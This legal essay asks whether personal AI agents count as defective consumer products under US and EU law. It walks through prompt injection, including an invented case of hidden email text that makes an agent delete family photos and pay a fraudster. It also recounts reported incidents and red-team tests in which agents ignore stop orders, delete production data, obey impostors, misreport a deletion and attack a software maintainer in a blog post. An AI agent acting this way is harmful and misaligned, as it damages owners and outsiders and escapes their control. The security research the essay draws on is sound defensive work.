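# Regulating autonomous personal agents as hazardous consumer products

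## Personal agents and the basics of product law

A personal agent is software built on a language model that carries out tasks for one person through that person's accounts, files and devices. A language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to produce text in reply to text. A personal agent can send an email, buy a ticket or delete a file, whereas a chatbot only gives its user something to read. Product law holds makers and sellers responsible for dangerous goods, partly through lawsuits and partly through public agencies. Judges and legislators developed most of it with cars, power tools, household chemicals and toys in mind. During 2026 personal agents went from a hobby for programmers to a mass-market service, and lawyers began to argue over how well those rules fit software that acts in its owner's name.

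### One task, from message to charge

The best-known free agent is OpenClaw, which the Austrian developer Peter Steinberger released in November 2025. It runs on the user's own computer, and the user commands it through chat apps such as WhatsApp or Discord. According to Krebs on Security (2026), it is most useful when it has "complete access to your digital life", including the user's inbox, calendar, files, programs and browser.

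Suppose the owner types "book the cheapest flight for my conference next week" into WhatsApp. This example comes from Yao's *Acting with AI* (2026), which proposes a way to divide legal responsibility when agents cause harm. The message goes to a harness, such as OpenClaw, which is the program around the model that gives it tools, memory and permissions. The harness combines the message, notes from earlier sessions, and a list of the available tools with short descriptions into a long block of text. It then sends the text to a language model, usually on an AI company's servers.

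The model can only return text. Some of that text has a fixed form that the harness recognises as a tool call, which gives the name of a tool and its inputs, such as a web search for flights to Chicago on the 14th. The harness checks the call against its permissions and, if nothing forbids it, runs it. It then adds the results, which are also text, to the block and sends everything to the model again. The cycle may repeat dozens of times while the agent opens the airline's page, compares fares, finds the conference dates in the calendar and fills in the passenger's name. Then a tool call submits a card number, which is the first step to change anything outside the computer. The airline now has the money and the owner has a ticket, possibly to the wrong city.

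Yao contrasts this with asking a chatbot to draft an email, where the user reads the draft and chooses whether to send it. With an agent, the path from instruction to result is long and branching, and at any step it can depart from what the user meant or the developer expected. Nobody wrote the path in advance, and nobody has to be watching, since OpenClaw also runs on a schedule and starts tasks without a new request.

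The model receives the owner's words and the airline's web page in the same stream of text, and it can tell them apart only by labels and its training. If a page, file or email contains a sentence phrased as an order, the model may wrongly treat it as an instruction and produce a tool call to carry it out. This is called prompt injection.

### Who supplies the parts

OpenClaw's abilities come largely from skills, add-ons that third parties often write and that users can download from a public repository, ClawHub. Skills resemble apps, except that the agent selects and combines them itself. Colin Shea-Blymyer, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Goldman (2026, *OpenClaw is the bad boy of AI agents*) that a small mistake in the permissions can therefore grow into something much worse once the agent starts chaining skills together.

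Commercial agents combine the same parts differently. Meta launched one, Muse, in September 2026, with a free tier and subscriptions at $20 and $100 a month. According to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026), Muse runs on a virtual machine (a simulated computer) in Meta's cloud. A separate system, Sentinel, allows each action the agent proposes, blocks it, or refers it to the user.

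| Part | What it does | OpenClaw | Muse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Produces text, including the tool calls | An AI company of the user's choice | Meta |
| Harness | Runs tool calls, keeps memory, applies permissions | The OpenClaw project, free of charge | Meta, including Sentinel |
| Skills and connections | Add abilities such as payment or file access | Often third parties, through ClawHub | Meta and partners, such as Stripe for payments |
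| Hosting | The machine on which the agent runs | The user's own computer | Meta's cloud |
| Settings | Fix which accounts the agent can reach and which actions need approval | The user | The user, within limits that Meta sets |

The last two columns differ greatly in legal terms. A person harmed by Muse has one obvious company to pursue, while a person harmed by OpenClaw may face a model company, a volunteer project, the anonymous writer of a skill, and questions about their own choices during setup. Those choices are often poor. James Wilson, a technology editor for the security programme Risky Business, told Krebs on Security that many people start OpenClaw on a laptop without the isolation he would insist on.

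The actuary James Li notes in *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents*, written for insurers, that no jurisdiction treats AI agents as legal persons. An agent therefore cannot be a defendant, and responsibility has to fall on a person or company. A California law that Yao cites, AB 316, prevents defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending themselves solely on the grounds that it acted autonomously.

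### How many people use them

The available measure of OpenClaw's use is its number of stars on GitHub, the site that hosts its code. Li reports that the project gathered 80,000 stars within days in late January 2026 and more than 260,000 by March. This is a poor measure because a star is only a bookmark. Some people who starred the project never ran it, and others run it without having starred it. Nobody keeps a register of installations, and anyone can copy the program.

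Mark Zuckerberg told analysts on 21 October that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up an agent with Meta's Muse, and that a quarter of them used it daily (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*). The 10 million figure counts accounts. The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users*, which drew on internal data from the first weeks after launch, reported that just over 3 million people gave Muse at least one prompt a week and more than 4 million used it in some way. Muse probably had on the order of a few million regular users in the autumn. They use it mostly for shopping, and their average purchase is above $200, so a single mistaken order can be expensive.

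OpenAI's rival product, Dots, began more narrowly in September, as a feature for subscribers paying $100 a month. On 2 December, the company opened it to the $20 tier and to users in the European Economic Area, the UK and Switzerland (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*). OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives the example of a television whose price drops by $300 after the user buys it. The agent notices, checks the shop's price-match policy, and files for a refund once the user approves. Dots can also sign in to websites with credentials from a password manager (Ortiz, 2026, *Dots opens up*).

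### Compensation and regulation

Product liability is the duty of makers and sellers to compensate people harmed by a defective product, and it takes effect when an injured person brings a successful claim. Product safety regulation is the set of public rules and agency powers meant to keep dangerous products off the market or get them corrected, whether or not anyone has been harmed. For example, if an electric heater sets curtains alight and burns down a family's house, the family can sue the manufacturer. At the same time, the Consumer Product Safety Commission, the US agency for household goods, can press the manufacturer to recall every heater of that model, including those that have never caused a fire.

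In the United States, product liability is mostly state law, much of it made by judges. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, professors and practising lawyers, summarises this law in volumes called Restatements, which courts often follow but don't have to. Safety regulation comes mainly from federal statutes. In the European Union, a 2024 directive sets liability rules that each member state writes into its own law, and the General Product Safety Regulation governs safety. The new directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, one week after OpenAI opened Dots to European users. Products placed on the market earlier remain under the 1985 directive.

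### Three kinds of defect

A product can be dangerous without being defective. Kitchen knives cut people every day, and their makers aren't liable for the injuries. The American Law Institute's 1998 Restatement sorted defects into three kinds, and most US courts use some version of the scheme.

- A manufacturing defect is a departure from the maker's own design. One heater leaves the factory with a loose wire while the rest of the batch is fine.
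- A design defect is a danger present in every unit because of how the maker designed the product. No heater in the range has a switch that cuts the power when it tips over. Here the claimant usually has to point to a reasonable alternative design, meaning a feasible safer design that would have prevented the harm at acceptable cost.
- A failure to warn lies in missing or inadequate instructions or warnings. The heater is safe until someone dries a towel on it, and the manual is silent about towels.

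Some states keep an older test for design, under which a product is defective if it was more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. The EU directive applies one test to every type of defect. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires, and a court considers, among other things, how the maker presented it. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes the agent as "secure", and a claimant could cite that description.

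Software fits the American scheme a little awkwardly. Copies of a program are identical, so a manufacturing defect in the ordinary sense would require something like a corrupted download. Language models complicate this because they usually choose among likely continuations partly at random, so the same installation can handle a request correctly one day and botch it the next. It seems more natural to treat the botched output as a property of the design than as a faulty unit, since every copy has the same chance of producing it.

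### Negligence and strict liability

To win a negligence claim, a claimant must prove that the maker took less care than a reasonable maker would have taken. Strict liability does not require proof of carelessness. The usual starting point in US law is *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products*, which the Supreme Court of California decided in 1963. William Greenman was shaping wood on a home power tool when the piece flew out and struck him on the forehead. Justice Roger Traynor held the manufacturer liable because it had put a defective tool on the market, knowing that buyers would use it without inspecting it for defects, and the defect had injured someone. He reasoned that the companies that sell defective products should bear the cost of such injuries, rather than victims who cannot protect themselves.

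Strict liability is somewhat less strict than its name suggests. The manufacturer of the heater with the loose wire is liable even if its quality control was excellent. But for a bad design or a missing warning, the Restatement's tests require a foreseeable risk and a reasonable precaution that the maker left out, and proving those comes close to proving negligence. Disputes about agents will mostly concern design and warnings, so the choice between strict liability and negligence may matter less in those disputes than the names suggest.

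Much then depends on what "foreseeable" means. Yao points out that a developer cannot predict which particular error a model will make on a new input, and that a user cannot predict which steps an agent will take. Other scholars answer that courts can define foreseeability more generally, since any developer knows that agents will sometimes go wrong in recognisable ways. Yao agrees that this justifies some duty of care but objects that it does not settle how to divide the blame between developer and user. The objection is fair, but juries have long assigned percentages of fault in cases where the facts were less clear than those recorded in a log of tool calls.

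### What "hazardous" means

Ben Seri, co-founder of the security company Zafran, told Goldman that ordinary users should experiment with OpenClaw as if handling highly explosive material in a chemistry lab. This is sensible safety advice, but OpenClaw does not fit easily within the legal definitions, which Congress wrote with physical materials such as explosives in mind. Under the Federal Hazardous Substances Act of 1960, a substance is hazardous if it is toxic, corrosive, flammable or the like, and may cause substantial injury or illness during customary or reasonably foreseeable use.

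The Consumer Product Safety Act of 1972 is broader. It gives the Commission power over a "substantial product hazard", which includes any defect that creates a substantial risk of injury to the public, given how many units are in circulation and how severe the risk is. But the Act defines risk of injury as a risk of death, personal injury, or serious or frequent illness. European law calls a product "dangerous" if it is not safe, and defines a safe product as one that, in normal or reasonably foreseeable use, presents no risk or only minimal risks that are acceptable given a high level of protection for consumers' health and safety.

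Both systems cover foreseeable use as well as the use the maker intended, which helps anyone who wants to regulate agents. Both also centre on bodily harm.

### The running case

Hed Kovetz, a cybersecurity expert, told CBS News in *Should you trust personal AI agents with your money and data?* that he would love the help but will not give a commercial agent his email or bank details, because outsiders could exploit it or it could go beyond its instructions. The programmer Simon Willison describes the first danger as a "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside, which together leave the data open to theft. An agent that has the first two and the power to spend and delete can cause a household accident like the one in the following invented case.

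The Harlans keep a personal agent on the laptop in their kitchen. It reads the family's email, can pay with a card that Nina Harlan entered during setup, and can open, move and delete files. On the first evening, Nina clicked through a series of permission prompts and chose "always allow" for payments and file changes. One screen included a note, which she does not remember, that messages from strangers might mislead the agent.

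Some weeks later an email arrives that looks like a notice from a photo-storage company. The visible text thanks the family for moving their albums to the cloud. Below it, a paragraph in white letters on a white background tells any AI assistant to finish the transfer by deleting the local folder, then pay the outstanding balance of $1,800 through a link. When the agent works through the inbox on its nightly schedule, the model treats the hidden paragraph as an instruction. One tool call deletes the only copy of eleven years of family photographs, and the next sends $1,800 to a fraudster nobody can trace. The card issuer has so far declined a refund because the payment came from the family's own computer, with a card they had authorised for the purpose.

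Nobody is hurt, and the laptop works as well as it did the day before.

The case has two versions. In the first, the agent is a free open-source program like OpenClaw, with a model from an AI company and an email skill that a stranger published in a public repository. In the second, the Harlans pay a company $20 a month for a hosted agent that reaches the laptop through the company's app. The company supplies everything except the settings.

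## Recorded failures of personal agents

The Harlans are fictional, but real users have lost data and privacy in several of the same ways. The recorded failures have five main causes: the agent misreads or loses its owner's instruction, takes an action nobody asked for, obeys text from a stranger (prompt injection), or runs a skill written to do harm, or its owner's settings leave it open to anyone on the internet.

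Security reports give a rough idea of how common some of these failures are. *Then there is prompt injection, a malicious email,* (2026) sorted reported OpenClaw problems by the software weakness behind each one. Weak access control, which includes agents acting beyond their permissions, accounted for 35.3% of the weaknesses, exposure for 18.4%, injection for 16.7%, and running untrusted code, such as skills, for 11.7%. One user who had connected OpenClaw to Discord and Telegram complained that it began sending messages on Discord and Instagram without permission. The shares cover only reported weaknesses, and a security study is unlikely to include cases where an agent misunderstood its owner.

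### Misread and lost instructions

*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical agent that deletes files still in use because they match the word "old". The fault lies partly in a loose instruction.

In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's Superintelligence Labs, told OpenClaw to go through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". The same routine had worked well on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that the harness had to compress the earlier text to fit the model's limits, a step called compaction, and the compressed version left out her instruction to wait. The agent began deleting emails. A screenshot that Willison (2026) describes shows Yue asking at 6:00 p.m. what it was doing and ordering it to stop at 6:01, 6:02 and 6:03, while it went on issuing commands.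 She could not stop it from her phone and ran to her computer. By then it had deleted more than 200 emails, according to *Meta head Summer Yue loses 200+ emails to rogue OpenClaw agent* (Çıtak, 2026).

The rule about asking first existed only as a sentence in the model's prompt, so once the harness dropped that sentence, nothing else stopped the agent from acting without asking. The successful trial on a small inbox also misled someone who works on this kind of problem professionally.

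### Actions nobody asked for

Chris Boyd, a software engineer in North Carolina, set up OpenClaw in late January 2026 to send him a news digest at 5:30 every morning. After he gave it access to iMessage, it sent more than 500 messages to him and his wife and spammed other contacts, according to a Bloomberg story published in The Star as *OpenClaw user says AI went rogue, highlighting risks of agents* (2026). The story does not explain why. The agent may have misread an instruction, but Boyd had not asked for anything like 500 messages.

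Peter Steinberger, OpenClaw's creator, told Bloomberg that the tool was unfinished. He said that the main security breaches came from users who had not read its guidelines, and that he meant it for technically skilled people who understood the risks. Boyd roughly fit that description, and he later wrote his own security patches, which few households could do.

Commercial assistants have drawn milder complaints of the same type. In August 2026, the investor Katie Jacobs Stanton reported that Instinct, a Spear Street Technology assistant then in private access, had sent an email from her account without checking with her. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1674* (2026), the email was innocuous, but Stanton lost trust in the assistant and disconnected it. The company said it was taking such concerns seriously and had made changes to prevent some actions.

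Another tester, the product founder Claire Vo, cut Instinct off from her Google account and three hours later received a summary of her emails. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1675* (2026), Instinct had kept copies of her emails, the latest dating from before the disconnection. Disconnecting the account had not removed its access to those copies. In a privacy complaint about Muse, a writer found that it had read private messages without permission, according to TechRadar's *Meta Muse AI caught snooping through messages without permission*.

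An agent can also harm someone who never installed it. In February, Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the charting software matplotlib, closed a code contribution from an OpenClaw agent. The agent then published a blog post accusing him of prejudice, apparently without a specific order to do so. Willison (2026) quotes Shambaugh's view that an AI had tried to bully its way into the software by attacking his reputation.

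The PocketOS case involved a business coding agent. PocketOS sells software that car-rental firms use for reservations and payments. On 24 April 2026 its founder, Jer Crane, was using Cursor, a programming tool running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, for a routine job in a staging environment, which is a copy of a system kept for testing. The agent found an access token with very broad powers and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, which hosted PocketOS's data. Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) describes a single command that removed the live database and its volume-level backups. According to the AI Incident Database, Railway later helped recover data and patched its safeguards.

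In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, Crane blames the agent, Railway's interface and an industry that markets safety faster than it delivers it. No consumer bought this product, but the Harlans had also given an agent a credential, in their case a payment card, that could be used for much more than any single task.

### Strangers' instructions

The fullest public evidence on agents that obey the wrong person comes from tests. For *Agents of Chaos* (2026), Shapira, Wendler and colleagues ran six OpenClaw agents for two weeks early that year while twenty AI researchers tried to break them. Four agents used the Chinese model Kimi K2.5, and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Each had its own isolated virtual machine, permanent storage, an email account and access to the chat service Discord. The agents could run any command on their machines, in some cases with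 administrator rights, and rewrite their own instruction files.

Most of the failures began with a request from someone other than the agent's owner. Agents ran commands, moved files and disclosed email for almost anyone, provided the request did not look openly harmful. One researcher invented an urgent deadline and obtained a list of 124 email records, then the full text of nine messages unrelated to the request. Another agent refused to give out the Social Security number in an email but, when asked for the whole email, provided it without redacting the number, bank details or medical information.

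A tester changed their Discord display name to match that of an agent's owner. In the existing channel, the agent checked the account's permanent ID and refused the tester's requests. In a new private channel, it had no record of the earlier exchange, accepted the name, deleted its memory and configuration files, and handed over administrative access. After the two-week test ended, a researcher used the same trick to get an agent to email its contacts a fabricated accusation against a named person.

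The recorded case closest to the Harlans' email involved a shared document. A researcher persuaded an agent to help write a "constitution" for its Discord server and to keep a link to it in memory. The researcher could still edit the document, and later added special days with their own rules. When prompted to check it, the agent followed the new rules, tried to get other agents to shut down, and removed people from the server. It also sent the link to other agents without being told to.

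Some of the damage was out of proportion to the request. One agent had promised to keep a stranger's secret but had no tool for deleting a single email, so it wiped its own email setup. It reported the message deleted, but the message was still in the online mailbox. Another researcher complained, with some justification, that an agent had published their name, and pressured it into deleting parts of its memory and agreeing to leave the server. Two agents told to answer each other's messages kept doing so for at least nine days. Agents also let a tester fill their owner's email storage with about ten large attachments and never warned the owner.

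The eleven main cases are mixed. In one, the Chinese model's provider cut off replies on politically sensitive subjects. In another, two agents helped each other download research papers, which was hardly a failure. Five further attempts did not go as the testers had planned. Agents refused to forge an email sender, to alter stored email records, and to follow commands hidden in encoded text or an image. Two agents recognized that a claim that an impostor had taken over their owner's accounts was false, though they checked it by asking the account under suspicion. In the last attempt, one agent complied with a tester's request to move a file, while another refused and then warned the first.

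Shapira and colleagues did not try to estimate how often agents fail. They recorded only some of the unsuccessful attacks, and several people had tried the name change before it worked. The agents were also less independent than "autonomous" suggests, because scheduled jobs often failed to start and a human prompted most actions. However, an OpenClaw agent on a family laptop can by default reach every file on it, which is more access than these isolated agents had.

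A test in June 2026 more closely resembled ordinary email fraud. *Phishing for Lobsters* (2026), by the security company Varonis, describes an OpenClaw agent named Pinchy that the company connected to a Gmail inbox containing invented business records. The testers tried four scams on the agent, each under generic instructions and under strict ones that told it to verify identities, and used two models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4.

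- An outside Gmail address, posing as the team leader "Dan", asked for access to a system during a supposed emergency. Pinchy found the passwords and keys in the mailbox and sent them. Both sets of instructions failed.
- A casual message asked for the week's customer list. Pinchy sent details of 247 business customers, again under both sets of instructions.
- A fake gift-card offer led to a fraudulent web page. Under the generic instructions Pinchy opened it and filled in made-up details before identifying the fraud. The strict instructions blocked it at once.
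- A malicious application asked for access to a Google account. Pinchy inspected the request, visited the destination and stopped before granting access, under both sets.

GPT-5.4 was more cautious than the other model on web forms, but both fell for requests that sounded like a colleague. Varonis sells data protection and has a commercial interest in alarming results, though it also reported the successes. It distinguishes "agent phishing", a believable request in a normal message, from prompt injection, which it reserves for instructions embedded in data. The distinction matters little to the person whose data leaves the mailbox, since in both cases the agent follows a stranger's instructions as though the owner had written them.

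In both tests, agents were better at spotting technical tricks than at doubting a plausible person. The email in the Harlans' case relied on white text on a white background. A good agent in late 2026 might well ignore that paragraph but still pay after a polite reminder from the "photo service". Data on how often such attacks succeed are scarce. Syed and colleagues cite a benchmark of 1,054 test cases in which injected instructions succeeded against a GPT-4 agent about one time in four, but GPT-4 is several generations old.

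### Malicious skills

Early in 2026, anyone with a GitHub account more than a week old could publish a skill on ClawHub. Attackers exploited this in a campaign called ClawHavoc, which the security company Koi disclosed on 1 February. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) describes how the attackers gave their skills names similar to those of popular ones and inflated download counts and ratings to move them up the listings. Once installed, the skills stole browser passwords, access keys and cryptocurrency wallet data. One of them looked like a harmless weather assistant, according to *ASTELD* (2026).

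Counts of malicious skills vary widely. *SKILLLITE* (2026) cites a Cisco estimate that ClawHavoc had planted more than 800, about 20% of the skills on ClawHub. It also cites a much larger survey by Liu and colleagues that found a far lower rate. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) reports a small number that researchers checked by hand.

| Who counted | What they examined | Malicious skills found | Reported in |
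|---|---|---|---|
| Koi Security | 2,857 skills on ClawHub | 341 (12%) | *ASTELD* |
| Antiy, by 5 February | ClawHub | At least 1,184, from twelve accounts | *Towards Secure Agent Skills* |
| Bitdefender | More than 10,700 skills on ClawHub | At least 824 (about 8%) | *ASTELD* |
| Researchers using an automated scanner | A saved copy of ClawHub | 76, each confirmed by hand | *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* |
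| Liu and colleagues | 98,380 skills from public registries | 157, confirmed by their behaviour (0.16%) | *SKILLLITE* |

Cisco's 20% and Bitdefender's 8% are based on nearly the same number of bad skills, so the total number of skills behind each must be very different. The hand-checked 76 is a minimum because the researchers had no time to review everything their scanner flagged. It also counts copies of the same skill separately. Liu and colleagues pooled several registries and required behavioural proof that a skill was malicious, which would lower the rate. A few publishers can also greatly affect any count. One account contributed 677 of Antiy's 1,184. *MalSkillBench* (2026), which collected 703 malicious skills from ClawHub, concludes that they reflect a few large campaigns, most of them familiar kinds of software crime in a new setting.

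Skills can be unsafe through carelessness as well as malice. In an earlier survey, summarised in *SkillProbe* (2026), Liu and colleagues audited 31,132 skills and found that 26.1% had at least one vulnerability, meaning a flaw that someone could exploit. Most developers of these skills presumably meant no harm. ClawHub has since begun scanning skills after publication.

None of these figures measures how many people installed a bad skill. The most recent survey, *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026), was designed to reflect actual use more closely. It covered 6,309 listings on two marketplaces between 28 July and 25 August, excluding skills that nobody installs, which endanger nobody. It also excluded the most popular skills, which already receive scrutiny, so its sample does not represent either marketplace as a whole.

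### Installations open to the internet

By default, OpenClaw's control panel accepts connections only from the computer it runs on, and the documentation recommends a protected connection for remote use. Some owners put the panel directly on the public internet anyway. Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* (2026) searched for web pages with the panel's titles and found 21,639 on 31 January. Cruz's *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))* reports more than 30,000 between 27 January and 8 February.

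Another company, SecurityScorecard, found 40,214 installations at 28,663 internet addresses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances*, so the total depends on whether one counts programs or addresses. SecurityScorecard's figure later in February was 135,000, while Censys counted 63,070 on 31 March. longform.social attributes the difference to the dates and to what each company measured. Exposure usually falls as owners install fixes, but SecurityScorecard's *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI into an Attack Surface* reports that it rose because new users were arriving faster than old ones corrected their settings.

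An open installation is at risk but has not necessarily been broken into. SecurityScorecard found 40,214 open installations, rated 63% of them as vulnerable, and linked 549 (about 1.4%) to earlier breach activity. Attackers look for such systems. A decoy server run by the SANS Internet Storm Center (2026) logged 52 searches for files connected with OpenClaw and other AI tools between 10 March and 13 April.

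### What the record leaves out

Nobody counts the tasks that personal agents complete safely, so the cases above cannot be used to calculate a failure rate. Millions of people use Muse alone, so a few dozen published complaints would fit either a very low failure rate or a high one that mostly goes unreported. In *I've been using an AI agent for a month*, Bhatia (2026) describes using Instinct to manage email, track flights and handle daily chores, and finding it extremely useful while still worrying about privacy, but experiences like this seldom become news.

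The reports are also a self-selected sample. Yue, Stanton, Vo and Crane all had professional standing and an audience, and Boyd could diagnose and patch the software himself. A family that lost its photographs would more likely complain to a bank or a relative, or fail to work out what had happened. Journalists prefer strange cases, and the security companies that did much of the counting sell protection against the problems they count.

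In 2026, AI laboratories' own test agents broke into outside systems, which led to official investigations. These incidents are not part of the record of consumer harm because no consumer was using the agents.

People in the cases above lost email, business data, privacy and time, but none suffered bodily injury. The thieves behind malicious skills were after passwords and cryptocurrency. Some of those affected, such as Boyd's contacts and Shambaugh, had never chosen to use an agent. These cases are weaker precedent for the Harlans' loss of $1,800 than for the loss of their photographs, because in none of them did an agent pay a fraudster on the fraudster's instruction.

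## Whether an agent is a product, and which losses the law counts

The Harlans lost photographs and money, and nobody was hurt. Before a court considers whether their agent was defective, it has to decide whether the agent is a product and whether the law compensates losses like theirs. A program that runs partly on a company's servers may be a service, which product liability doesn't cover. Product liability also compensates only certain kinds of loss, so a family with an obviously faulty agent can still recover nothing.

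### Books, compasses and apps

Under section 19 of the 1998 Restatement, a product is "tangible personal property distributed commercially for use or consumption". Other things, such as electricity, also qualify if they are distributed and used much like tangible goods. Services do not qualify. A program is intangible, so lawyers argue mostly about how closely its distribution and use resemble those of tangible goods.

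Courts first addressed this question in cases about books and games. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms and eating a poisonous mushroom. A federal appeals court refused to hold the publisher strictly liable. It treated the book's paper and print as a product but not its ideas, partly because authors might hesitate to write if every error exposed them to strict liability. Other courts reasoned similarly about Dungeons & Dragons, and about video games and films that parents blamed for a school shooting.

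The court in *Winter* also considered aeronautical charts, which earlier courts had treated as products. It compared a chart to a compass, since pilots use both as instruments, and the encyclopedia to a book about how to use a compass. It suggested that software that fails to do what it was designed to do might also count as a product, like the compass.

Later courts have disagreed about whether software is a product. In 2020 a federal appeals court held that a risk-scoring tool New Jersey judges used when deciding whom to release before trial was not a product. The court reasoned that nobody distributed the tool commercially and that it gave judges information and guidance. In 2022 a Florida trial court held that Lyft's app was a product in a suit by someone a Lyft driver had hit. The plaintiff claimed that the app had distracted the driver, so the case did not depend on any idea the app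 expressed.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, talked at length with chatbots playing fictional roles on the app Character.AI, and died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, along with its founders and Google. The company asked a federal court to dismiss the case, arguing that the app was a service and that the First Amendment protected its users' right to receive the chatbots' words.

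In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the case go forward. She separated the content of the conversations from the app's design. Garcia complained that the app did not confirm users' ages, offered no way to report problems, gave its characters human mannerisms and did not let users exclude indecent content. In Conway's view, the harmful conversations were possible only because of these alleged defects. She therefore treated the app as a product so far as the claims arose from defects in the app, and not from ideas or expressions within it.

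Conway also allowed claims of negligence and failure to warn, and a claim that Google had supplied a defective component. Garcia alleged that Google had contributed technology and taken a substantial part in building its models into the app. Agents often run on another company's model, so their users could try the same argument against that company.

On the First Amendment, Conway said only that she was not prepared at that stage to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. The defendants had compared the characters to those in video games without explaining why text assembled by a language model is speech, and a better-argued motion might have succeeded.

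Lawyers disagree about how much Conway decided. *AI-Based Technologies and Products Liability Law* (McWaters and Stubblefield, 2026) reads the ruling as a finding that the app is a product. The law firm Arnold & Porter's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* (2026) says the question remained open. The first reading is closer to what Conway wrote, but her finding is limited. She was ruling on a motion to dismiss, so she had to assume that Garcia's factual allegations were true, and other courts need not follow a trial judge. In July 2025 she refused to let the defendants appeal immediately, and the parties later settled, so no higher court has reviewed her reasoning.

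Critics doubt that the ruling would have survived. The law professor Eric Goldman suggested in his blog post *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that early wins like this one might give plaintiffs false hope. In its case summary, *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, the free-speech group FIRE calls the First Amendment analysis cursory. FIRE's criticism seems right, since the judge mostly postponed the constitutional question.

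### Rulings since Garcia

The most important later result did not depend on whether platforms are products. In March 2026 a California jury found that the companies behind Instagram and YouTube had negligently designed and operated their platforms, and that this negligence was a substantial factor in harming a young woman who had used them as a child. A judge in the same group of cases had ruled in 2023 that social media platforms are not products under product liability law, but had let the negligence claims proceed. Also in 2023, a federal judge handling a parallel set of cases instead examined the platforms' functions one by one and found some of them close enough to tangible goods to be treated as products.

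Both routes led to a dispute about design. Classifying an agent as a product still matters because strict liability can reach businesses that sold a defective item without being careless, and because the claimant doesn't have to argue over whether the company owed a duty of care.

In February 2026 a California court grouped suits against OpenAI under the title "ChatGPT Product Liability Cases". McWaters and Stubblefield take this as a sign that courts are receptive to the product liability theory. It is a weak sign, because grouping cases does not decide their merits.

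By contrast, in a New York case in December 2025, a federal judge dismissed claims by customers of the betting company DraftKings, who said its design had made them addicted. Arnold & Porter report that she relied on a rule of New York law that product liability theories require physical injury. On that reading, it made no difference whether the app was a product, because the plaintiffs' losses were not physical injuries. Some members of Congress support a bill that would classify certain AI systems as products.

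### Why an agent's acts look less like speech

In the cases about books, games and chatbots, the harm came about because someone read or heard something and then acted on it. Nobody in the Harlan household read the hidden paragraph or the two tool calls that followed, so it would be odd to describe the deletion as an idea that the family received.

A company could reply that a tool call is text, and that courts have sometimes treated computer code as speech. In a 2001 case about a program that unlocked DVDs, a federal appeals court agreed that code can be speech but upheld an order against posting the program, because the order was aimed at what the program did. A claim about a deleted folder is also aimed at what a program did, and awarding damages for it would probably not suppress any message.

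Because a stranger wrote the email, the company might also rely on Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects online services from being treated as the publisher of other people's content. That defence also fits the case badly, because the Harlans would be complaining that the company's software followed the instructions in a fraudulent email, not that the company let them see it.

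Agents also produce a lot of ordinary speech. The OpenClaw agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh in a blog post caused harm through what people read, so a suit over that post would resemble a defamation case much more than a case about a power tool. A court would have to examine the particular act, as Conway examined the particular features of Character.AI.

The harder objection is that an agent performs a service. The law judges a human assistant who books the wrong flight by the standard of reasonable care, not as the seller of a product. The hosted agent that the Harlans rent for $20 a month does the same kind of work, on a company's computers, for as long as they pay. But the company designs one system for everyone, no human professional exercises judgement over a particular family's inbox, and customers cannot inspect the system. These are close to the reasons Justice Traynor gave in *Greenman*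 for making manufacturers bear the cost of accidents. A claim about specific missing safeguards would probably survive an early motion in a court that found *Garcia* persuasive. In other courts, the family would do well to plead negligence too.

The free agent is easier to treat as a thing because the family downloaded a copy and ran it on their own laptop. But section 19 also requires commercial distribution, and a volunteer project that charges nothing may not qualify. The New Jersey tool did not count as a product partly because it was not distributed commercially.

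### The European definition

The European Union has settled most of this argument by legislation. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) defines "product" as all movable things and expressly includes software, whether the program sits on a device, runs in the cloud or comes as a subscription. It also treats the provider of an AI system as a manufacturer. The Harlans' hosted agent would plainly qualify as a product. Free and open-source software is excluded if its developers supply it outside a commercial activity.

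Information is still not a product. The exclusion covers the content of media files and e-books, and bare source code. It follows older decisions, such as the 2021 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice that an Austrian newspaper was not liable as a manufacturer after a reader followed its health column and left grated horseradish on her ankle for hours instead of minutes. A chatbot that gives bad medical advice may raise the same issue under the new rules, but an agent that deletes a folder does not, because the drafters had in mind damage that software causes "through its execution".

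Which directive applies depends on whether a supplier placed the product on the market, meaning first made it available in the Union, before or after the cut-off of 9 December 2026. This is simple for heaters, since each one reaches the market on a particular day, but a hosted agent has no separate units. OpenAI, which opened Dots to European users a week before the cut-off, could argue that Dots stays under the 1985 directive. A customer could answer that each new subscription is a fresh supply, or that a later update changed Dots enough to make it a new product, which the new Directive allows for. The choice of directive matters because the 1985 text does not mention software, and its list of compensable losses does not include data.

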